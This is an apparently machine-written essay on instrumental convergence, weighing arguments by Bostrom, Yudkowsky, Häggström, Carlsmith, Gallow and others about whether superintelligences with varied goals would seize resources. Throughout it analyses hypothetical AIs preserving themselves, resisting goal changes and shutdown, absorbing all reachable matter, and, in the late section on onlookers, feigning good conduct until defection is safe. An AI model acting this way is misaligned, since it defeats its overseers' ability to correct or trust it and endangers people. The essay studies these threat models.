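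These machines don't need a separate urge to live. They protect themselves when that helps their goals and sacrifice themselves when that helps more, just as a chess program gives up a pawn to win. An agent with such an urge might try to survive even when sacrificing itself would serve its goal better.

Most agents we know have several goals, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that survival can serve one of them without serving the whole set. A mother may want to live to see her children grow up and still run into a burning house to save them. This objection doesn't affect the first three machines, because each has only one goal. It could affect the civilization optimizer, because flourishing includes many things. If people did better running their own affairs, the machine might serve them best by shutting down.

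### Thinking, technology and knowledge

Bostrom measures the value of information as the difference between the expected value of the best decision an agent could make with the information and that of the best decision it could make without it. Suppose a paperclip maximizer can send out only one mining ship. It knows that one of two asteroids contains enough iron for 100 billion clips and the other contains none, but not which. If it guesses, it can expect 50 billion clips. A survey that identified the right asteroid would raise this to 100 billion, so the machine would give up as many as 50 billion clips for the survey.

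Information that could never change a decision is worth nothing to such an agent. People often enjoy learning things they will never use because, according to Yudkowsky, natural selection gave humans curiosity as an independent drive. A paperclip maximizer could do all the research it needed without being curious. It would study metallurgy in great detail and ignore medieval poetry unless the poetry helped it make paperclips.

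Better thinking helps for a similar reason, since an agent that reasons well makes fewer bad decisions. To improve its thinking deliberately, the agent has to understand that it is a program whose results depend on how well it runs, which a superintelligence would presumably know.

Intelligence also takes resources to maintain, and Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. The button-presser also stays in one place, but it would have to keep thinking because new threats could always appear. A paperclip maximizer might behave more like the sea squirt. Once it had used all the other matter it could reach, it could turn most of its own computers into paperclips and keep only enough to guard the clips.

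An agent can also improve its thinking without making it perfectly consistent. If someone's probabilities don't add up, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Bostrom notes that this risk matters little to an agent that never bets, so it may have better uses for its time than removing every inconsistency.

Whether a technology counts as better depends on the agent's goal. Bostrom gives the example of the Luddites, handloom weavers who opposed mechanized looms that made textile production more efficient but threatened their work. A cheap way of turning diamond into graphite would help a pencil manufacturer but threaten a diamond maximizer. Even a superintelligence with no rivals might avoid developing weapons that one part of its empire could use against another.

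Arbital suggests that agents would generally do their research early, because an invention made early can be used more often. Suppose a century of research stops all production but then raises output by 1%. With a million years of production ahead, the agent loses 100 years of output and gains almost 10,000. With only 5,000 years left, it would lose 100 and gain 49, so it should keep producing instead.

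### Keeping the same goal

In a well-known thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee that he would kill them after taking it. His concern for the potential victims is enough reason to refuse, even if he has no special attachment to his present character.

The same reasoning applies to a paperclip maximizer that could rewrite its own goal. If it came to want staples, it would make staples and there would be fewer paperclips. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* argues more generally that an agent that cares only about maximizing a utility function will never choose an action that it predicts would change that function. Bostrom considers keeping the goal even more fundamental than survival for software agents, since a copy with the same goal can carry on the work but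 the same machine with a different goal won't.

The argument covers only terminal goals, so a paperclip maximizer would still switch from steel to another metal if that made more clips. The civilization optimizer might also change its view of what flourishing is, as people do with their own values, while still aiming to promote it.

Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might change even its terminal goals. It might want to have a certain kind of goal, for example because it wants to become compassionate. It might also simplify a complicated goal if storing it takes more memory than it is worth. A diamond maximizer whose utility function included a long clause about a form of diamond that will almost certainly never exist might make more diamond by deleting the clause and using the memory for something else. An agent may also adopt promise-keeping as a terminal goal if others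 would refuse to cooperate with it otherwise.

The philosopher John Danaher, in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, finds this last exception odd. He suspects that the agent would keep its old goal and only pretend to have changed it. This seems plausible if its partners can observe only its behaviour, but in Bostrom's example, they can check whether the goal has really changed.

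### Would it reason its way out of paperclips?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that people who worry about paperclip maximizers use "intelligence" in two senses. These people mean general intelligence, which covers everything humans can do with their minds, when they say that a superintelligence would escape human control, but only instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goal one has, when they say that it could have any goal. But a superintelligence is supposed to surpass humans in virtually every domain, including ethical reasoning. Müller and Cannon therefore expect it to recognize that killing everyone for paperclips is wrong, and to change its goal.

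Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with a superintelligence that wants to win at Go. Believers in instrumental convergence readily imagine it deciding to rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or to kill all humans to improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't just as well realize that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström answered that the machine could consider this idea but wouldn't necessarily accept it. If "better" means "wins more Go games", the claim about promises is false, all else being equal, and intelligence helps an agent reject false claims. If "better" means "in keeping with the Ten Commandments", the machine could agree with the claim and not care, just as an atheist can know what a religion forbids without feeling bound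 by it.

He also asked how a paperclip maximizer would decide whether protecting ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips. While deciding, it would still judge each goal by how many paperclips would result, and keeping the paperclip goal would almost always result in more.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't use some more fundamental standard. Häggström replied that the real goal of a machine that did so was to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not to maximize them. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which is the point in dispute.

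Häggström thinks Müller and Cannon can be right only if there is an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and any such agent that discovers it will act on it. Philosophers disagree about all three conditions. Häggström doubts that they all hold, but he accepts that a paperclip maximizer would probably give up its goal if they did.

Bostrom's earlier reply was that a superb planner might lack a faculty needed for full moral understanding. It might then be worse than humans at ethics and so not count as a superintelligence by his own definition, but it would act the same whatever we called it. The real disagreement is whether understanding morality would change what the planner wants, and better planning alone doesn't settle that.

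Häggström does think a paperclip maximizer would change its goal under the right threat. He imagines a more powerful AI that can read its source code and wants to protect ecosystems. If the paperclip maximizer adopts the same goal, the stronger AI will create and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. If it refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. Giving up its goal would lead to more paperclips, so the machine rewrites itself. Gandhi might likewise take the pill if refusing it would get more people killed.

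Häggström notes that an agent using functional decision theory might refuse to give in to blackmail. Such an agent considers how its way of deciding affects others who can predict it, and blackmailers have little reason to threaten someone they know won't give in. But under the two classical approaches to decision theory, the paperclip maximizer gives up its goal.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) use cases like this in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* to separate two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version says that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. The ultimatum is a counterexample because a superintelligent paperclip maximizer facing it wouldn't keep that goal. The weak version says only that each combination is possible in some environment, which the ultimatum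 doesn't refute.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't act irrationally in the sense that the convergence thesis needs. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons), and the thesis relies only on the first. In their view, an agent that gives up a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

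A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *a timing problem for instrumental convergence* simplified one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this goal before the second day unless she does something on the first to preserve it. She paints on the first day but does nothing to preserve the goal, so on the second day she no longer wants a blue wall and stops. It is hard to say when she was irrational, because she was painting on the first day and no longer had the goal on the second.

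The critic answers that she was irrational when she decided not to preserve the goal, because she still wanted the wall blue and knew it wouldn't be blue unless she went on wanting it. Southan and colleagues reply that depriving your future self of something you will need is normally irrational, but not when that thing is the goal itself, because by the time you fail it is no longer your goal. The critic responds that means-rationality requires taking the necessary steps toward a goal you have now, whether or not you will still have it when you fail.

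The critic seems to have the better argument. Suppose a traveller wants to fly to see her sister tomorrow, but throws away her ticket today because she knows a drug she is taking will make her forget the trip. She won't miss the ticket tomorrow, but throwing it away still defeats the aim she has today. In the discussion, Rhys Southan accepted that preserving a goal is usually useful and can be rational. He denies only that instrumental rationality requires it, and he isn't predicting that AI systems will abandon their goals.

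The disagreement has little effect on the four machines because of how their goals are defined. Let sₜ be the state of the world at time t, V₀ what the agent values at the start, and Vₜ what it values at time t. Participants in the discussion contrasted agents that maximize the expected values of two different sums:

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

An agent that maximizes the first sum judges the whole future by its present values, so it has a reason to keep its goal. An agent that maximizes the second judges each moment by whatever it will value then. If it could, it would change its values to something very easy to satisfy, such as the existence of empty space. Arbital's paperclip maximizer is of the first kind, because its utility function counts every second that a clip exists, even if the agent no longer values clips by then.

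The timing problem is therefore more of a challenge to the claim that any rational agent would preserve its goal. One participant argued that people will probably build AI systems of the first kind anyway, partly because humans are roughly like that. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it relies on more assumptions than Bostrom and Omohundro might like, since they wanted a conclusion that applied even to a very alien superintelligence.

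### Where the plans part

The four plans begin to differ in the choice of materials. If the paperclips are steel, the paperclip maximizer needs mostly iron, while the diamond maximizer needs carbon. If both could make elements by nuclear fusion, the paperclip maximizer could get energy while making its raw material, because fusing helium into carbon releases energy and so does continuing from carbon to iron. The diamond maximizer would have to stop at carbon, and it would have to spend energy to break iron back down. The button-presser could use whatever made the best walls and repair machines. A civilization of beings like us would need a mixture that included water and oxygen.

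They would also arrange the material differently. Paperclips and diamonds count equally wherever they are, so the paperclip and diamond maximizers could keep their products near where they found the material. This would reduce transport and prevent a single disaster from destroying everything. The button-presser has one button to protect, so it would have to bring supplies to the button or use distant outposts to intercept threats. A civilization could also spread out for safety, but its members might want to live near one another.

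Spreading out makes it harder to keep every part working toward the same goal. A paperclip depot a thousand light years from the central computer would wait at least two thousand years for an answer to a question. It would need a local intelligence that could handle emergencies by itself, and the paperclip maximizer would have to make sure this intelligence kept wanting paperclips.

The machines would also start production at different times. Suppose a paperclip maximizer has enough matter for N clips, which would all last until some final date T years away. If it makes them now, it gets NT clip-years. If it spends another century gathering and increases its matter by a fraction f, it gets N(1 + f)(T − 100). Waiting is better if:

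f > 100/(T − 100)

With a trillion years left, the paperclip maximizer should keep gathering matter as long as the next century would increase its supply by more than about one part in ten billion. This assumes that it can't gather and produce at the same time, though in practice it could start making clips from any metal it didn't need for expansion. The same calculation applies to the diamond maximizer, but not to the button-presser, which has no production to postpone. The civilization optimizer can gather and produce at once, because people can live good lives while helping to settle new planets.

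Paperclips, diamonds and buttons can't notice or respond to threats, so the first three machines would have to use some of their resources for guards, with the number depending on the dangers they expected. A universe full of paperclips might therefore also contain many intelligent machines guarding them. The fourth machine, the civilization optimizer, would produce sapient beings who could help defend themselves. They could spot an approaching comet, work out what to do and teach their children to watch for the next one. But they could also go to war with one another, so the machine would have to plan for conflicts within the civilization it was trying to protect.

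## Why include a superintelligence with a good goal?

The flourishing-civilization optimizer has a goal that many people share, yet it too would gather stars. Including it tests whether the other three machines gather stars because their goals are foolish. A reader who knew only those three might suspect so, since paperclips, diamonds and a pressed button would all be pointless things to devote a universe to.

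If the fourth machine would also gather matter and energy, the behaviour comes from pursuing a goal capably and doesn't require malice or a silly goal. Arbital concludes that a paperclip maximizer doesn't hate anybody, and that its programmers could cause a catastrophe without being evil or even intending to build a superintelligence.

However, Yudkowsky describes the fourth goal as an *intergalactic* civilization, which already assumes some of the expansion that the example should demonstrate. A fairer test would use a superintelligence that wanted whatever is best and had to work out how much of the universe that requires. That answer would depend on ethics as well as planning.

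### Useful and right

Arbital warns that a claim about convergence is not an ethical claim. Suppose a woman loves the oak tree in her garden. Most of the goals she might have had would favour cutting it down for timber, but she doesn't have those goals, so they give her no reason to do it. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer and a diamond maximizer would both use every star they could reach, but that doesn't settle whether humanity should.

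Yudkowsky adds that instrumental strategies are the wrong kind of thing to be ultimate values. Doing research early, for example, is a sensible way to plan a project, but it is clearly not an ultimate value. Someone who looked for moral truths in what all intelligent agents do would find only strategies like this one.

A strategy that suits a paperclip maximizer can also be the right one for a superintelligence with a good goal. Yudkowsky remarks that unused matter does nothing until its protons decay or the expansion of the universe tears it apart, whereas people made from it could have fun. (Physicists have never seen a proton decay, but the stars will burn out in any case.) He says only that some people find this compelling. A paperclip maximizer's interest in the matter is no argument against using it for a good goal, just as a murderer's interest in a sharp knife is no argument against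 surgery.

### What an onlooker could infer

The explorers who found metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet guessed that somebody had built them. Yudkowsky describes their reasoning as Bayesian, meaning they compare how probable the discovery would be under each explanation. Suppose they thought beforehand that one planet in a million has industrial builders. With builders, the chance of finding such a structure is 1 in 100. Without builders, the chance that rock and weather would produce one is 1 in 10¹⁵. The discovery is then 10¹³ times as probable with builders as without, which turns odds of a million to one against builders into ten million to one in favour.

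The same discovery gives the explorers almost no evidence about what the builders wanted. If car makers and computer makers are equally likely to lay pipes and cables, the explorers should be as unsure which they have found as they were before landing. Even if computer makers were twice as likely to lay them, the odds in favor of computer makers would only double.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) tried this kind of inference on a small scale. They moved a triangle around a grid with four coloured balloons and calculated, from its path alone, whether it was better described as a device that reacts to whatever is in front of it or as an agent heading for a balloon. They gave both descriptions equal odds at the start. When the triangle ran in circles, the path was hundreds of millions of times as probable for a device as for an agent. When it went straight to the magenta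 balloon, the path was about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device.

On a longer path, the triangle changed its target partway, and the calculation again overwhelmingly favoured an agent. But between the third and nineteenth steps, it showed only that the triangle probably wasn't heading for the magenta balloon, not which of the other three was its target. The demonstration is modest because the method was tried only in small grid worlds, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes, and because the result depends on which devices and goals the observer considers in advance.

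Astronomers have searched for alien industry on a similar principle. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) proposed looking for waste heat from other galaxies. Energy doesn't disappear, so a civilization that did work with the light of its stars would have to give that energy off again, mostly as heat that an infrared telescope could detect. The method needs few assumptions about what aliens want. A galaxy of paperclip factories and a galaxy of happy people would both glow in the infrared, though a civilization that stored most of its energy, as the button-presser might, would be dimmer.

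The same reasoning applies to good and bad goals. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 superintelligences have good goals and 800 have bad ones, and that 95% of each group would acquire all the resources they could. That makes 190 good acquirers and 760 bad ones. An onlooker who sees one of the 1,000 start to take apart an asteroid belt should therefore still think there is a 20% chance that its goal is good. Seeing one hold back would be equally uninformative, because 10 good and 40 bad ones would do so, and 10 is also 20% of 50.

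The result changes if good goals more often favour restraint. Suppose only 60% of the good superintelligences would acquire everything they could, while 95% of the bad ones still would. The chance that an acquirer is good falls slightly, to 120 out of 880, or about 14%. But 80 good and 40 bad ones would now hold back, so a superintelligence that held back would have a two-thirds chance of being good. How much an onlooker can learn therefore depends on what a good superintelligence would do.

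### Would it expand?

The case for expansion is simple if additional good lives make the world better, since the fourth machine would then meet the one-more-joule condition.

Restraint also achieves less if others don't practise it. Wright and colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for explaining the absence of aliens by saying that advanced civilizations choose not to spread. That explanation has to hold for every species throughout its history. Wright's team credits this objection to Michael Hart, who pointed out in 1975 that a people uninterested in space travel in 600,000 BC might feel differently a thousand years later. A superintelligence with a stable goal might never change its mind like this, but its neighbours might still spread, and one of them could turn the stars it left alone into paperclips.

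*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) reported the survey's first result, that civilizations using energy on the scale of a whole galaxy are very rare in the nearby universe. Capable agents might be rare, or they might choose not to expand. If Hart was right, rarity is the better explanation, and the result is no evidence that good agents would choose not to expand.

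Some people argue for restraint on principle. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (Elvis and Milligan, 2019) proposes that humanity use at most one eighth of the Solar System's exploitable material while economic growth remains exponential. An economy that has used an eighth is only three doublings from using everything. At 3.5% growth a year, that takes about 60 years, and people are bad at noticing exponential growth in time to stop it.

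This is mainly an argument for poor forecasters to be cautious. Elvis and Milligan would allow an exception for anyone with a reliable way of stopping growth, which a superintelligence might well have. A machine could also respect their limit and still acquire far more than humanity ever has, since one eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times the Earth's estimated iron ore reserves.

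Other proposals would give a superintelligence a stronger reason to leave matter alone. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) describes a conservationist view that people have ethical obligations to planets and moons themselves, and should leave them as intact as possible. A superintelligence that accepted this view would often prefer a plan that used even one joule less energy.

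A superintelligence with a good goal might still seek control of a great deal of matter. If it were guarding a wilderness, for example, it might station lookouts around distant stars and keep enough energy in reserve to fight off intruders such as paperclip maximizers. It would then share the subgoal of controlling resources, but not the subgoal of using them up. For the other three machines, there is little reason to separate these subgoals, because they seek control of matter mainly to use it.

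### Nicer than a paperclip maximizer

A superintelligence may also want to build where people already live. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, starts from an awkward resemblance between total utilitarians and the paperclip maximizer, nicknamed "Clippy". A total utilitarian believes that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing. A superintelligence with that belief might want to fill the universe with hedonium, a name for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human bodies produce pleasure very inefficiently, so it would have the same reason as a paperclip maximizer to take them apart.

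Even with a richer idea of wellbeing, people as they are would probably still be an inefficient way to produce it. If the fourth machine simply adds up quality-adjusted life years, its concern for sapient beings doesn't protect any particular one. It might replace eight billion humans with a larger number of happier beings, since that would increase the total.

A rule against killing may not help if it allows exceptions when the stakes are high enough. Carlsmith notes that the wellbeing at stake can quickly exceed the rule's threshold. A superintelligence choosing what to do with whole galaxies would face stakes of that size all the time.

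Carlsmith thinks decent people differ from paperclip maximizers both in what they want more of and in how they treat agents with other values. He discusses Yudkowsky's thought experiment about a man trapped in a computer run by extremely slow aliens, whose society the man would like to change. The man could kill them all as he escapes, but if he is nice he won't, because the aliens don't want to die and he counts that as a reason in itself. Carlsmith doesn't conclude that we should satisfy every preference equally, because some are sadistic.

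He then imagines a group of humans who obey the law, treat their neighbours kindly and fill their garages with paperclips bought with their own money. By ordinary liberal standards, this is as much their own business as stamp collecting would be. Carlsmith extends the case to a whole civilization of peaceful paperclip makers, with no suffering and very little happiness. He thinks a visitor who could put its factories to better use should still mostly leave it alone.

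Settling unclaimed galaxies is different, because nobody has to lose a home. Carlsmith thinks it would be a catastrophic waste if his law-abiding paperclip makers ended up with nearly all of them, but he compares preventing this to a race for uninhabited land rather than to defence against an invader. He also admits that respect for boundaries doesn't guarantee a good future. Everyone could follow the rules while love and joy disappeared, so agents who care about these things need enough power to preserve them. A nice superintelligence would therefore still have a reason to gather resources.

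In the replies to *Being nicer than Clippy*, one commenter objects that utilitarians can already count personal freedom as part of what makes lives go well. That would make the fourth machine more reluctant to interfere, but a large enough gain elsewhere could still outweigh anyone's freedom. Another commenter points out that boundaries can be abused. If every simple mind has a claim that others must respect, someone could manufacture billions of minds to claim more space.

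A third commenter would keep resources until we know what is right. Our descendants can always give the universe away later, but if they discover after a million years of study how it should be used, they will regret having already given most of it away. Carlsmith replies that a handful of programmers could use this argument to justify seizing power from the rest of humanity, promising to share it if they decide that they should. The commenter answers that other people would have good reason not to trust them, and that the plan would invite conflict. Holding unclaimed stars in reserve is easier to defend because it takes nothing from anyone, though it may still shut out others who hoped to settle there.

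Other superintelligences might have good goals too. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith asks whether two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would look like paperclip maximizers to each other once each had the power to remake a galaxy. If small differences in values matter that much, several good superintelligences might race one another for the same stars.

### What the fourth machine shares

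A good superintelligence would probably share the subgoal of controlling much more matter and energy than it started with, whether to support more people, protect a wilderness or keep stars from a worse owner. But it would not necessarily take everything within reach, and a nice one wouldn't take what belongs to somebody else. Yudkowsky describes the straightforward plan for a paperclip maximizer as absorbing all reachable matter, which a good superintelligence might refuse to do.

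An onlooker should therefore pay more attention to how a superintelligence acquires resources than to whether it does. If 90% of the 200 good superintelligences in the earlier example, but only 10% of the 800 bad ones, would leave an inhabited planet alone, then one that did so would have a 180 in 260 chance of being good, or about 69%, up from 20%.

But a bad superintelligence might behave well for as long as that was useful. One of Carlsmith's commenters observes that a ruthless agent can keep up a reputation for following norms, then stop following them when it can get away with it. If 85% of bad superintelligences spared the planet for that reason, a superintelligence that spared it would have only about a 21% chance of being good. The onlooker would learn more from a superintelligence that spared the planet even though it could take it without any risk of punishment.

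## How can four examples support a claim about most goals?

Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, and Yudkowsky illustrates it with four he chose. Even if a superintelligence with any of these four goals would gather every star it could reach, we wouldn't know what share of other possible superintelligences would do the same.

He picked the four goals to make a point, so we can't treat them as a random sample. Had he drawn them at random, we could compare how likely all four were to lead to acquiring resources under different assumptions. The chance would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%, if 90% of goals did so, and 0.5⁴, or about 6%, if only half did. Four out of four would therefore favour the 90% figure over the 50% figure by about ten to one.

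His choice of examples is also skewed towards open-ended goals. There could always be more paperclips, more diamond and more flourishing. The button goal is open-ended too, because the machine has to keep the button pressed "for as long as possible", and it wouldn't need a fortress if it had to press the button only once.

Critics can also list goals that count against the claim. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligence that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible, so stopping to hoard resources would delay it. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin suggests the goals of buying a stick of gum at the corner store right now and of belonging to the middle class, which extreme wealth would rule out. Adding the goal of switching oneself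 off makes four examples against the claim. Neither list shows which kind of goal is more common.

The four machines are better evidence about what convergence depends on. Paperclips and happy people have almost nothing in common, so a shared need for matter must come from the structure of the goals rather than their subject. That structure meets the one-more-joule condition, and any goal that had it would lead to the same behaviour, however strange the goal was. We still need to find out how many goals have this structure.

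### A test with programs

On Arbital, Yudkowsky outlines a way to make "most goals" more exact:

1. Choose a simple programming language, such as Python 2 without most of its libraries, and a simple way of writing its programs as strings of bits (0s and 1s).
2. List every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long.
3. Keep the programs that could serve as utility functions. Such a program takes a description of an outcome and returns a number within a realistic amount of time. It must also be regular enough that an agent with realistic computing power could search for plans that score well.
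4. For each remaining program, ask whether the best plan an agent could find lies inside X, the strategy in question.
5. If the answer is yes for at least 90% of them, call X convergent.

The length is limited because the claim is about goals with a compact description. In ordinary text, 1,000 bits is 125 characters, about one sentence. Yudkowsky describes the 90% threshold as arbitrary.

Nobody could run this test as written. There are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ strings of the permitted lengths, and to judge even one program we would need to know what a superintelligence would do in our universe to maximize it. Yudkowsky therefore appeals to intuition at the last step. X passes if, given what we believe about the universe, it seems to us that at least 90% of the functions would lead to plans inside X. The test clarifies the claim that most goals lead to acquisition but adds no evidence for it.

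Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect resource acquisition to pass. He thinks an agent would take only the minimum it needed if its utility function penalized large effects on the world and it could also fully meet its goals in a limited region with limited effort, and that few programs would happen to have both features. He seems right that the penalty would be rare, since somebody would have to write it in deliberately. But the milk delivery involves no such penalty, and hoarding would still interfere with it. If a limited goal is sometimes enough by itself to make hoarding counterproductive, there are more exceptions than Yudkowsky's argument suggests.

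### How much each goal counts

A claim about most goals needs a rule for how much each goal counts. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an introduction to some of the mathematical work, rephrases the question of whether "most" utility maximizers resist shutdown as how likely an agent is to resist it, given some prior beliefs about the agent's utility function. People with different prior beliefs can get different answers about the same set of goals.

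An invented population of 100 goals contains ten goals for each of ten products. One of the ten is to make as many of the product as possible, and the other nine are to make an exact number, from one to nine, and then stop. We assume that only the ten open-ended goals lead to unlimited acquisition.

Suppose that 10 of 100 possible goals are open-ended and lead to acquisition, while the other 90 stop at a set number. If every goal counts equally, 10% lead to acquisition. But we might think simpler goals are more probable, and halve a goal's weight for every extra bit in its description. A goal that stops has to include a number and an instruction to stop. If these take seven bits, it has 1/128 of the weight of an open-ended goal. The 90 goals that stop then weigh about 0.7 in total, compared with 10 for the open-ended goals, so about 93% of the weight is on goals that lead to acquisition.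 We could also weight the goals by what customers order. If 19 orders in 20 specify a number, that share falls to 5%.

| How goals count | Weight of open-ended goals | Weight of goals that stop | Share leading to acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| By simplicity | 10 | 0.7 | 93% |
| By customers' orders | 1 | 19 | 5% |

Resource acquisition passes the 90% test under one weighting and fails badly under the other two. If we allow numbers up to 99, the share falls from 10% to 1% when goals count equally. Under the simplicity weighting, it falls only from 93% to just under 90%, assuming a second digit takes four more bits to write.

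The Arbital test counts every program equally, which seems to match the first row of the table, but counting this way can heavily favour simple goals. Many languages let programmers add comments that the computer ignores, so the same goal can appear in the list many times with different comments. Shorter programs leave more room for comments, so a goal that takes 100 fewer bits to write would appear about 2¹⁰⁰ times as often. The simplest utility functions give every outcome the same number, and an agent with one of these would have no reason to prefer any plan to another. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) excludes such functions by assumption, and anyone running the Arbital test would probably have to do the same.

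"Most possible goals" may also differ greatly from "most goals a developer would produce". Most possible arrangements of bricks are heaps, for example, even though bricklayers mostly build walls. Yudkowsky accepts this distinction and says his claim describes the space of possible agents, not what any laboratory will build. He grants that developers might try to make systems that don't gather resources, and might succeed. But he argues that they would have to do it on purpose, and that if they failed, their systems would gather resources by default.

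That last step treats a failed attempt as something like a random draw, and it usually isn't one. A cook who makes a mistake with a soup generally ends up with a worse soup. In the invented population, a developer who wrote the wrong number would still get a machine that stops, but one who left out the instruction to stop would not. The share of dangerous goals would depend on which mistakes developers tend to make, how training turns their intentions into goals, and whether they wanted something limited, such as filing one tax return, or something open-ended, such as earning as much money as possible.

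### Desires drawn at random

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, but it doesn't specify how probable each goal is. Gallow suggests that someone who accepts the thesis should treat a superintelligence's desires, if nobody designed them, as a random draw from all possible desires. He accepts this for the sake of argument, though he thinks one could reasonably object that an AI system trained for a task would be more likely to want to do that task. He then asks what such a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, would probably do.

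Gallow first separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis conflates: that Sia would benefit from having resources, and that it would be rational for her to pursue them. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Predicting what Sia will do requires the second claim.

His model has a finite number of possible worlds, each a way that everything might turn out. Sia's utility function D gives each world W a number, D(W), and she chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The random draw of D meets three conditions:

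- Before the draw, we expect every world to satisfy her equally well.
- For each world, D(W) is as likely to be a given amount above this expected value as the same amount below it.
- Learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

Each world includes the act Sia chose, so she may like or dislike an act for its own sake. For example, she might prefer not to interrupt her calculation of pi to take over the Earth.

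Gallow proves that for any two acts, A and B, Sia is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A. This is because every set of desires that favours A has a mirror image, in which each world that was above the expected value is equally far below it, and vice versa. The mirror image is equally probable and favours B. The result holds even if A is "acquire resources" and B is "don't".

In a one-off choice among more than two acts, Sia may be more likely to choose some acts than others, but each of the n acts has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen. With three acts, that minimum is 25%, so none of them can have a probability above 50%.

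Gallow finds three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance, and it requires the further assumption that the values of D follow the same bell curve for every world. The value of an act with a certain outcome is a single draw from that curve, so it may be very high or very low. A gamble's expected utility averages several draws, so it tends to lie nearer the middle. Similarly, an erratic runner racing two steady ones with the same average time is the most likely to win and also the most likely to come last. An act with a certain outcome would beat two coin flips, each between two other outcomes, about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if all three acts were alike. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources generally leaves less to chance. If Sia improves her own mind, she might leave more to chance, because she can't predict what she will choose once she is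 smarter.

Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose that if she keeps them, she can later choose between prizes a and b, but if she changes them, she will certainly choose a. Keeping her desires lets her choose whichever of two worlds she likes better, while changing them leads to a third. If how much she likes each world follows the same bell curve, each is equally likely to be her favourite, so she keeps her desires with a probability of two thirds. This confirms one item on Bostrom's list, at least in simple cases.

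The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. For example, suppose Sia sees a different prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If she knows what all 100 prizes are, she takes the first only if she likes it best. The chance of that is 1%, so she almost certainly waits.

Gallow argues that this isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and she gets the same choice again each time she survives. Most of her possible plans then involve playing at least once, so if she picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably play. The example works because staying safe ends the game, whereas in ordinary life death is usually what ends a person's choices. But it shows that the bias depends on the situation.

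Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false, and that the three biases he describes give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. A bias can raise the probability of an act and still leave it low. People asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely choose either. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who discuss Gallow's results, add that an AI system might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. A state can seek power without destroying rival states, perhaps because it cares a little about their people.

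### Plans and classes of plans

A reader of Gallow's draft objected that his models contain no acts like gaining resources or improving technology, which put an agent in a better position later. The reader proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers that lasts for a million time steps, where resources give the agent more control over the numbers. In that world, most agents with random utility functions would presumably gather resources early and use them later. Gallow replied that his results cover every decision, including this one, and that for any two complete plans, Sia, the agent in his models, is equally likely to prefer either.

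This is true, but the convergence claim is about a whole class of plans, not a pair of them. An agent that hates paperclips would reject the plan "gather iron and make paperclips", as the mirror-image argument implies. But it might well prefer another plan that involves gathering iron, such as using the iron to build machines that destroy paperclips.

Suppose that nine plans begin by acquiring resources and one doesn't. If all ten have certain outcomes, with values drawn from the same bell curve, the best plan is an acquiring one 90% of the time. Gallow accepts that Sia is biased towards acquiring if it leads to more plans, but he points out that those plans may also be less predictable, which counts against them. He doesn't know which bias would be stronger in the reader's example. With these invented numbers, Sia would still acquire resources about 76% of the time if each acquiring plan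 had four equally likely outcomes and the other plan's outcome stayed certain. She might not if there were fewer acquiring plans or if they were less predictable.

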